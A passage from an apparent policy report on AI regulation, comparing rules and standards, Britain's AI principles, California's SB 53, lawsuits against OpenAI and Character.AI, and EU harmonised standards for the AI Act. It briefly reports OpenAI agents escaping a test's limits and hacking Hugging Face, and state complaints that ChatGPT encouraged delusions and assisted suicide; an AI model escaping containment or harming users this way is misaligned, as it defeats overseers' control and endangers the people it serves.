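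For credit and similar decisions, a regulator could therefore make readable models the default and let a lender use an opaque one if it shows, on its own data, that the gain in accuracy is worth having. For scans, where the choice is often between an opaque model and none, trials in use should carry more weight. Readable models would still need rules about explanations. Even with a model as simple as f = 2a + b, the lender has to choose a baseline before it can tell the applicant the main reason for a decision.

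## Who turns a goal into a test

Someone has to choose that baseline. A legislature could write it into the law, a regulator could set it for all lenders, each lender could pick its own, or a judge could settle it after a refused applicant sues. Any of the four could also decide every other part of a regulatory test that a principle doesn't specify. They differ in what they know, whose interests they serve and whether they act before or after someone is hurt.

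### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because its authors settled in advance how fast people may drive. A ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a police officer or judge decides afterwards what was excessive. (Technical standards, such as the specification for an electric plug, are mostly rules in this sense.)

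The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two. As Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains, a rule usually costs more to create, because its authors have to work out the answer beforehand. A standard usually costs more to use, because people have to predict what it requires of them and a judge has to work out the answer when a case arises. If D is the extra cost of writing the rule, s is the saving each time someone applies it, and n is the number of times, the rule is cheaper overall when

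D < n × s

Suppose a precise rule on explaining credit refusals costs £2 million more to write than one that only requires explanations to be "meaningful", but saves £500 in legal advice and officials' time per case (the figures are invented). The precise rule breaks even at £2,000,000 ÷ £500 = 4,000 cases. A case is any occasion when someone needs to know what the law requires, so a lender asking its lawyers before launching a model counts as one, even if nobody sues.

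At 1,000 cases a year, the rule recovers its cost after four years. Whether it lasts that long depends on how fast the technology changes.

| How long the rule stays usable | Cases | Saving | Result after the £2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10,000 | £5 million | £3 million gained |
| 4 years | 4,000 | £2 million | Break-even |
| 18 months | 1,500 | £750,000 | £1.25 million lost |

Revising a rule is cheaper than writing a new one. If each revision cost £400,000 and lasted another 18 months, the regulator would gain £350,000 from each and recover its early loss a little over seven years after the first version took effect. But a rule will already be out of date when it takes effect if officials need two years to write it and developers replace the system it covers every 18 months.

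Some uses of AI produce far more cases than others. Lenders refuse credit so often that even a short-lived rule can recover its cost, which may help to explain why American officials wrote such detailed comments on refusal letters. If the leading developers released 20 frontier models a year, a rule that lasted two years would cover only 40 releases and would have to save £50,000 on each. It might save that much, because assessing one model can occupy specialists for weeks, but the officials would have little room for error.

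Kaplow also argued that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard that a court will interpret later. But a simple rule fits some cases badly. For example, California's computing-power threshold for frontier models is easy to apply but appears to miss most of Anthropic's recent models.

### Britain's five principles

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI that set out five broad principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It asked existing regulators to interpret and apply them in their own fields, so that the medicines regulator would deal with medical AI and the financial regulator with AI in lending.

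Ministers followed this with guidance in February 2024. *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (UK government, 2024) describes the principles as voluntary and leaves their use to regulators' discretion. On safety, it suggests that regulators communicate the level of risk in their field, which it says "will require defining what safety, security and robustness mean" there. The guidance therefore leaves the hard step, defining these terms, to regulators. It also refers them to technical standards, including one on how organisations manage AI, but does not endorse any.

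The government planned a second phase, with more detailed guidance by summer 2024, and a third, in which regulators would work on joint tools for problems that cross their boundaries. Sanchez-Graells, in *Initial guidance on pro-innovation AI regulation*, called the approach very tentative and noted that the third phase had no timeline. The government lost office in the July 2024 election. In October the law firm RPC wrote in *UK AI regulation* that the second phase "hasn't yet arrived".

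Ministers asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. Each was to describe the steps it was taking, the AI risks in its sector, and its ability to deal with them, according to the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024). That collection, published in May, contains thirteen updates from bodies as different as the Bank of England and the schools inspectorate, Ofsted. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK Regulatory Outlook May 2024* (2024) found "wide variation" between them. Some regulators had spent considerable time on the subject, while the energy regulator, Ofgem, was only beginning.

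The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had an advantage because it already had binding rules to which it could attach the principles. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* describes how, for fairness and explainability, the FCA pointed to the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA can fine a firm that breaches this duty, which puts a penalty behind the voluntary principle of fairness. But "good outcomes" is itself a broad standard, so the principle still has no defined threshold for compliance.

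Progress has been slower in the legal profession. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, was among the thirteen in 2024. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a minister said that the government had written to the board asking for its plan to regulate AI safely (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### One word, five regulators

Fairness was the first principle that the four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) examined together. These are the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data protection, Ofcom for communications, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). They invited the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) to join the discussion. The DRCF's *Fairness in AI* sets out what each body works with.

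Suppose a mobile operator sells phones on credit and uses AI to set each customer's price. The model charges more to customers it predicts will stay, and customers over 65 end up paying £4 a month more on average. The meanings in the table come from the DRCF, and the last column applies them to this invented case.

| Regulator | Meaning of fairness in its field | Likely question for the operator |
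|---|---|---|
| ICO | Using personal data in ways people would reasonably expect, without unjustified harm to them | Would customers expect their phone records to affect the price? |
| Ofcom | Services that work as promised, reliably over time | Did the phone service work? |
| FCA | Good outcomes for retail customers, including vulnerable ones | Is the credit poor value for older customers? |
| CMA | Treating consumers fairly and competing without unfair hindrances | Does the pricing exploit vulnerable customers or shut out rivals? |
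| EHRC | No unlawful discrimination on nine protected characteristics, such as age | Can the operator justify charging older people more? |

The operator's price list could meet Ofcom's interpretation but not the EHRC's. Most participants in Ofcom's research thought personalised pricing was unfair, but Ofcom has no direct power over fairness in AI.

Much of this variation is legitimate. Parliament passed separate laws on data, competition and discrimination because they protect people from different things, and the DRCF notes that fairness sometimes means equal outcomes and sometimes equal treatment. The operator still has five questions to answer, and nobody has told it whether a difference of £4 or £1 is acceptable, or whether any difference is. The DRCF planned to look for common ground and then move on to transparency, but it can align its members' interpretations only as far as their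 laws allow.

### The argument over a British AI regulator

The new government at first accepted that the principles were not enough. In January 2025 it agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI-specific legislation was required, and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The consultation was delayed. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected this to exclude systems such as ChatGPT.

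Pressure grew during 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In a September letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance*, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, 2026). That month, Narayan wrote a general answer to another committee, saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

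Narayan was blunter at the Labour Party conference. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS whom Breese quotes, said this was an overstatement, since a developer who copies unlicensed material risks a civil suit from its owners but is free to train on licensed material. Copyright would also make an odd safety test, because it concerns who owns the training data, and a developer who had licensed all of it could still build a dangerous model.

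Two parliamentary committees want new law. One of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, described existing law as "patchy and confused" and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that a single regulator should set policy, monitor performance and have enforcement powers. The government had two months to reply, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed without any commitments.

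The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its ten gaps four days after that deadline. It wants a definition of acceptable harm, statutory access to models, independent checks of companies' safety claims and controls on models that companies use internally. It sees these as part of a larger programme that also includes a duty to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The AI Security Institute is the obvious public body to hold the new powers, but it would first have to become a regulator.

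In the June debate, the government opposed a single AI regulator for legal services, arguing that it would overlap with existing regulators and create uncertainty. Computer Weekly reports that regulators told Parliament they would prefer a coordinating body to a "super-regulator", because sector regulators know their own fields.

The objection is persuasive for legal services, which already have a regulator, but much weaker for the training of frontier models, where there is no regulator to duplicate. A solicitors' regulator can discipline a lawyer who files invented cases, but it has no authority over the company that trained the chatbot. Britain could therefore create a regulator for frontier developers and leave uses of AI to the sector bodies. Its reach would be limited because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. It would also start with the same undefined terms, so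 its founding law would need to either set a test or give it the power to write one.

### When companies write the document

California, New York and Illinois left much of the drafting to the companies. California's SB 53 requires a developer to write a safety framework that covers its own thresholds and how it assesses catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards and protects its models from theft. The developer must then follow that framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a maximum equal to 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million.

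All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute supports this approach partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Before these laws, a developer could abandon a published safety policy and face little more than criticism.

American regulators have long enforced privacy policies in a similar way. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused Snapchat, a messaging app, of deceiving users by promising that their messages would disappear, even though recipients could easily save them. Snapchat settled, but the case depended on its promise, and the Commission could not have accused a rival of the same deception if that rival had promised nothing about deletion.

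Comparing two hypothetical AI developers shows the consequences for safety frameworks. Each tests whether its model helps beginners with tasks related to biological weapons.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in the framework | Withhold any model that helps with more than 1% of the tasks | Withhold any model whose risk senior staff judge unacceptable |
| Test result | 2% | 10% |
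| Decision | Releases the model | Senior staff judge the risk acceptable and release the model |
| Follows its own framework | No | Yes |

The attorney general could pursue developer A, whose model gave less help, and might have no case against B. B's compliance shows that it followed the procedure it described, but not that its model is safe or that B is more careful than A. A's violation is more informative, because it shows that A went against its own earlier judgement of what was dangerous.

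The arrangement also gives developers a reason to draft vaguely, since a promise with a number in it is easier to break. SB 53 also lets them weaken a promise openly, provided they publish the changed framework and their reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

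An early dispute was about how to read such a document. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. A company that writes its own framework can explain what it meant, and an official who disagrees has no independent text to cite.

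Some evidence suggests that self-written plans can work. During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to write their own plans for reducing toxic chemicals, without dictating the contents. The economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories in a 2007 study and found that those under such laws improved more than the others. Writing a plan may have made managers look for savings they had overlooked. But the factories also had to report their chemical releases to a federal register, so Bennear could check the plans against a separate count of pollution. The frontier laws have no equivalent count, and because catastrophes are rare, a developer with a useless framework may go years without one.

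A legislature could require every framework to state a numerical threshold, the test used to check it and the result for each released model. Companies would keep the flexibility to choose their own numbers but would benefit less from being vague. Officials could compare the numbers and later turn the better ones into a common minimum.

### When courts decide afterwards

Courts can give content to a general duty without any new AI law. American negligence law requires people and companies to take reasonable care, and one way to decide what is reasonable comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution, B, was less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

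B < P × L

Suppose an age check would cost a chatbot company $5 million a year and prevent two serious injuries that a court values at $4 million each. The expected loss without the check is $8 million, which is more than the check costs, so leaving it out is careless. If the check would prevent only one injury, the expected loss is $4 million, and the company has been careful enough without it. Before launch, the company does not know which number a court will accept, or whether the judge will compare the cost with the expected loss.

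American states are now taking such questions about ChatGPT to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

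To decide whether OpenAI misled people, a court would have to work out what "safe" means to a parent who reads it. It might compare the number of dangerous answers with the company's advertising, or ask which safeguards OpenAI knew about and left out. Either approach would begin to define a test, using real injuries as evidence and enforced through damages or a court order. But the ruling would come years after the conduct, and it would not automatically apply to the next version of ChatGPT.

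Many lawsuits end before a court decides what the law requires. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided what care the company owed a child. A settlement may compensate the family and change the company's behaviour, but other developers learn little from it about their own legal duties.

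Colorado tried to write the general duty into an AI statute. Its 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that an AI system causes. To reduce uncertainty, the law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it carried out listed steps, such as an impact assessment, unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Companies still objected that the law was burdensome and vague, and the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

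It then rewrote the law before any court had interpreted the duty. The version that takes effect in January 2027 relies heavily on steps officials can verify, such as explaining an adverse decision within 30 days. These steps are closer to rules and easier to enforce than a duty of reasonable care, but a lender could explain each refusal on time and still run a model that discriminates.

### Whether to leave goals broad

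Supporters of broad goals point out that nobody can list in advance what AI systems will do. In evidence to the UK Parliament, a government witness argued that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where the technology is going. Older law gives this view some support. British courts still use the phrase "reasonably practicable", which judges interpreted for coal mines in 1949. The CJEU could likewise apply the GDPR's "meaningful information" to an automated credit check without a law on that specific technique.

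Broad goals also make it harder to satisfy the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. American accounting rules once allowed a company to keep a partnership's debts off its own books if outside investors supplied at least 3 per cent of the partnership's capital. Enron, an energy company, designed partnerships around that threshold to hide debt before it collapsed in 2001. A standard that required accounts to give a fair picture would have given Enron no threshold to design around. Volkswagen likewise designed its software around a fixed test.

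The argument from sector knowledge is also sound but incomplete. A medicines regulator already knows what a missed drug interaction does to a patient, while a central unit would have to learn it. But the uneven British updates of 2024 show that a regulator can know its sector and still lack a test for AI in it.

Montana's former speed law shows the main drawback of a broad goal. From December 1995, the state had no numerical daytime limit for cars on its highways and required only a "reasonable and prudent" speed. A patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour on a dry road, but neither the officer nor the state's lawyers could say what speed would have been legal. In 1998, the Montana Supreme Court struck down the rule as too vague to tell drivers what it prohibited. The legislature set a limit of 75 the next year. A company facing a large fine for an "unreasonable"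 AI risk could raise the same objection.

Vague goals also shift power towards the companies they are meant to restrain. A developer knows its own costs and test results, and can present a cheap precaution as the only practical one. A regulator with neither the data nor a fixed requirement has difficulty challenging that claim. Small companies gain less from this freedom than large ones because they cannot afford lawyers to argue over each interpretation.

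These drawbacks matter most where decisions are frequent and similar, as in lending and recruitment. Regulators should write rules for such decisions, even if they have to revise the rules every few years. For frontier models, where cases are few and nobody knows which measures will last, a broad duty with required disclosures is easier to defend, as long as someone other than the developer can eventually say what the duty requires.

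British safety law combines a broad duty in the 1974 Act with approved codes of practice, issued by HSE, on how to meet that duty for particular hazards. An employer may depart from a code, but in a prosecution it must then show that it met the duty in some other way. HSE can revise a code with a minister's consent, without a new Act of Parliament. A legislature could do the same for AI by keeping "meaningful explanation" in the statute and leaving the baseline, the sample and the pass mark to a code. Whoever drafted the code would then hold much of the power, and the EU gave that work largely to private standards bodies for its AI Act.

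## How the EU writes technical standards for its AI Act

Under the New Approach, which EU legislators adopted in 1985, a law on toys or machinery contains only "essential requirements", such as that a toy must not choke a child, and standards bodies supply the technical detail. The AI Act applies the same method to high-risk AI systems, with requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among other things.

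### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

The standards bodies are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards organisations from 34 European countries. The Commission starts the process by sending them a request that names the legal provisions needing standards and sets a deadline. They had already set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The national organisations appoint its experts, who write the drafts in working groups.

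Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that drafters have to choose their words carefully. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so the choice of verb can determine whether a company must run a test or only consider it. An annex matches the clauses to the parts of the Act they support.

When a draft is ready, the national organisations open it to public comment and then vote on it. The Commission checks the approved text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. That reference gives the standard its legal effect, called the presumption of conformity. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise.

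Companies do not have to use the standard, but a company that meets the Act in its own way has to persuade an authority that its method is good enough. Following the standard lets it point to a method the Commission has already accepted. The presumption of compliance applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as the Commission put it in a draft of its request, so a company that follows a standard on record-keeping gains no presumption about accuracy.

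Standards matter more under the AI Act because most providers of systems for the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, check their own compliance. An official who later inspects such a system may have no outside assessment, so a standard would be the main common reference.

### What a standard can add to Article 15

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, but it does not specify which metrics to use or what values to reach. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups.

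In its 2023 request, the Commission asked for standards on accuracy and robustness. It defined accuracy as a system's ability to do its task, which is broader than statistical accuracy, the share of answers that are correct.

CEN and CENELEC keep drafts confidential until the public comment stage, but Bisconti and Galisai describe what a general standard on robustness can specify. It can define families of tests for how a system handles unfamiliar data, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how it fails under stress. It can also require laboratories to report margins of error and variation between runs, and providers to supply a test environment in which others can repeat the measurements.

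Suppose a bank tests a credit model (the figures are invented). The model gives 1,000 borrowers a 10 per cent risk of default, and 130 of them, or 13 per cent, default. The gap is three percentage points, with a margin of error of about two. The bank then raises the stated income of 10,000 applicants by 1 per cent and finds that 180 decisions change, or 1.8 per cent. If the standard is precise enough, a laboratory repeating the tests should get similar figures, and an official could compare this bank's model with another's, but neither figure shows whether the model passes.

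| Part of the test | In Article 15 | What a general standard can add | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | Definitions, such as how well stated risks match actual defaults | Which properties matter most for lending |
| Measurement | No method | Families of tests, repeated runs, margins of error | The test data and the changes to try |
| Pass mark | "Appropriate" | A place where a sector can insert a number | The number |
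| Evidence | Accuracy levels in the instructions | Report formats, logs, a repeatable test environment | How much evidence is enough |

The Act itself sets the consequences of failing, which can include a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A general standard doesn't set a numerical limit because a sensible limit depends on the setting. For example, a screening tool might detect 90 per cent of ill patients and clear 90 per cent of healthy ones. In a clinic where 1 patient in 10 is ill, testing 1,000 people produces 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. In a general population where 1 person in 100 is ill, it produces 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The tool performs the same in both settings, but doctors in the second would soon learn to ignore it.

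Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose that general standards define the tests and sector standards set the limits. A clinical standard, for example, could set the minimum share of ill patients that a triage tool must detect, for a stated range of illness rates. A railway standard could use the same tests with different limits.

This division is sensible, but it leaves the threshold for compliance to a second set of documents. For products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, legislators have told the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both those laws and the AI Act. That instruction does not cover lending or recruitment. Unless someone writes a standard for credit models, the bank will choose its own limit and defend it as "appropriate".

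The European Commission's own criteria for standards are stricter than this arrangement. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A general standard that doesn't specify a pass mark can meet the criterion for tests more easily than the one against arbitrary choices. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

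### One standard in more than three years

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and also missed the extended deadline of August that the Commission set when it updated the request in June 2025. They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. The other standards, including those on accuracy and robustness, were still in development.

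The original deadline was unrealistic. The Commission estimates that European standards take six years on average, but the request allowed 23 months. At the average pace, work that began in May 2023 would finish in 2029. The drafters also started before the law was final, since legislators did not adopt the Act until June 2024.

The first standard covers quality management under Article 17, which requires a provider to have written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and incident reporting, and to make named staff responsible for them. It is easier to write than a standard on accuracy because companies have used quality management standards for decades and the standard does not need a pass mark for each use of AI. But it gives less assurance about the product, since a bank can follow every procedure and still build a model that predicts defaults badly. The presumption of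 conformity starts only when the Commission has cited the standard, and covers only the duties in Article 17.

The drafters could not adopt the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as it stood. The Commission found "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk. In international management standards, risk usually means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a lawsuit or a failed product launch counts. The Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage the risk to its own objectives by insuring itself against claims, without preventing the injuries that lead to them.

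CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work in autumn 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported two decisions by the CEN and CENELEC Technical Board to support the AI committee. Under an accelerated procedure announced that October, the two bodies could publish a standard straight after a favourable vote at the public comment stage, without the usual second vote. This saves months but removes a stage at which a national organisation could object to the final wording.

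### Why AI is hard to standardise

A plug standard works because any competent laboratory can measure the pins and get the same result. Many AI systems, however, give different outputs when run twice on the same input. Engineers can often prevent this in a laboratory by fixing the random settings and software versions, but those conditions may not match a live service that spreads its work over many machines. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories should aim to reproduce measured properties, such as an error rate within a stated range, rather than identical outputs.

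This solution still needs reliable measures, but many existing benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. A standard must also specify which updates to a model require a full new assessment, because repeating the assessment after every small update may be prohibitively expensive.

Data cause a similar difficulty. Many providers use data that other organisations collected, sometimes with poor records. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a standard that required complete control over data would block legitimate products, while one that ignored data could not ensure trustworthy behaviour. They would adjust the requirements to the risk, but someone would again have to judge how much control is enough for each product.

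One set of standards also has to cover very different uses. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. Even within one sector, the danger may arise outside the model. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of software that predicts machine breakdowns. Its predictions harm nobody directly, but after too many false alarms, maintenance staff may stop trusting it and miss a real fault. A test of the model alone would not measure how the staff react.

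The hardest choices concern fundamental rights. Suppose 80 of every 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 60 of every 100 in another. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80 people from the first group and 60 from the second. A bank that instead approved 70 from each would equalize the approval rates, but it would refuse 10 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 10 in the second who would not.

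As with the risks of nuclear power, engineers can calculate both outcomes, but their expertise does not entitle them to choose between the two. Legislators can make that choice and answer to voters for it, and courts can apply equality law to the facts of a case. But if the committee leaves the choice out of the standard, the bank will make it.

### How the delay changed the law

By late 2025, providers of high-risk systems faced duties from August 2026, but no standards were finished. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start after the standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, made those dates fixed.

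| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk duties were due to start. According to the Official Journal text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council made its decision on 29 June, though European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the adoption date. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

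Legislators cited the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as main reasons for the delay. They also changed the Act so that its high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are still missing. The regulation requires the Commission to have support measures ready "in due time", but it does not postpone the duties again if the Commission fails to do so. A provider without a standard would then have to work out for itself what Article 15 requires, which was the problem the delay was meant to solve.

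The delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was already on the market on the start date unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers further copies of the same type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can keep selling that design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other systems, how long the exemption lasts will largely depend on what counts as a significant change, and developers who often alter their models may lose it quickly.

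In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that the EU had only gained time. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and postponing them does not reduce them. Supporters of the demands can also object to the delay, because it helps only if the drafters use it to settle how to test these systems, and they had already missed two deadlines before legislators set the new one.

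### Whether private bodies should write these rules

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission had not made the drafting of AI standards transparent, inclusive or accountable. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September.

The group based its legal argument on two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that the public must therefore have access to such standards, which the standards bodies normally sell. The group concluded that the rule of law should also apply to how experts write them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients, and it wanted minutes and working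 documents to be public.

CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to leave the participating organisations. In their code of conduct, they also ask experts not to reveal who said what in a meeting, beyond what the official minutes contain. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes all ongoing projects as confidential and refers readers to their national standards organisation for details. The Commission told Anjinho that it holds no documents showing which companies or other organisations the experts work for.

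This secrecy makes it hard to tell how much influence industry has. Corporate Europe Observatory counted more than half of the committee's members as coming from companies or consultancies. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be roughly right, because they used different methods at different times, and a self-employed consultant might count as independent. Anyone could check the counts if CEN and CENELEC published the members' affiliations.

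A headcount also doesn't measure how much time people can give. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, while consumer groups and trade unions depend heavily on public grants. The Commission gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not only AI, and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million. Outsiders still have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every group.

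The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how companies build AI systems, and that companies will be the main users of the result. The Commission rejected the rules for its own expert groups because the rules' ban on conflicts of interest would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems.

This is a good argument against excluding industry experts, but it does not justify hiding whom they work for, since they could still take part if their employers were published. The Commission objects that disclosure could affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests. That may justify protecting a draft they plan to sell, but an attendance list has little sales value.

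The Commission has also changed how it describes its responsibility. In January 2025, it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" of standards and could only decide whether to endorse them (European Commission, 2025). A year later, it told Anjinho that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials observe the committee and advise on the law, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. After the Commission cites a standard, Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

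In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president, noted that the court had required access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover these documents because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the standard. This is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but it gives the public a right to read the text only after the experts have settled it, apart from the one period for comments.

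Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more open procedures and made several suggestions.

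The decision clears the Commission of acting improperly under the existing rules, but leaves open whether those rules suit standards that affect people's rights. Confidential drafting matters less for a plug standard, because buyers and manufacturers both want the plug to fit the socket. A lender and an applicant it has refused can want opposite things from a test of credit models, and the applicant is unlikely to be represented on the committee.

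### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, ignore the terms of the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It can do so only if it has not already cited a standard for the requirement and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable time. A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as under a harmonised standard, but one that departs from it must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

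CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, so the Commission had grounds to consider common specifications. In February 2026 it told Anjinho that it did not plan to use them. It preferred to support the committee and said it could issue guidance to fill gaps, though guidance does not carry the presumption of conformity. It would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

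Common specifications would deal with part of the legitimacy problem, because a public institution would write them and representatives of the member states would vote on them. They would not supply the missing test methods, because Commission officials would be just as unsure how to measure robustness and would have fewer engineers to consult. But the officials could decide questions that a technical committee has no mandate to settle, such as the largest difference in error rates between groups that a lender may accept. Deciding such questions would be the best use of the power, even if CEN and CENELEC deliver the tests.

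On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed changing the EU's general rules on standards to cut average development time from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications. Companies could use interim results to support their claims of conformity, and other standards organisations could contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised.

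The proposal also addresses some of the complaints about openness. It would strengthen standards bodies' duty to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and add transparency requirements. It would make free access to standards under EU law part of the rules, in line with the court's judgments.

Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so it may come too late for the first AI standards. Even a four-year average would be long for this technology. Letting companies rely on interim results could therefore help more than shortening the average, but it would give weight to texts that the national organisations have not yet approved.

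### Why the Code of Practice carries less legal weight

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Providers must document their models and have a copyright policy, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties took effect in August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these duties. It refers companies to a Code of Practice written by independent experts and published in July 2025.

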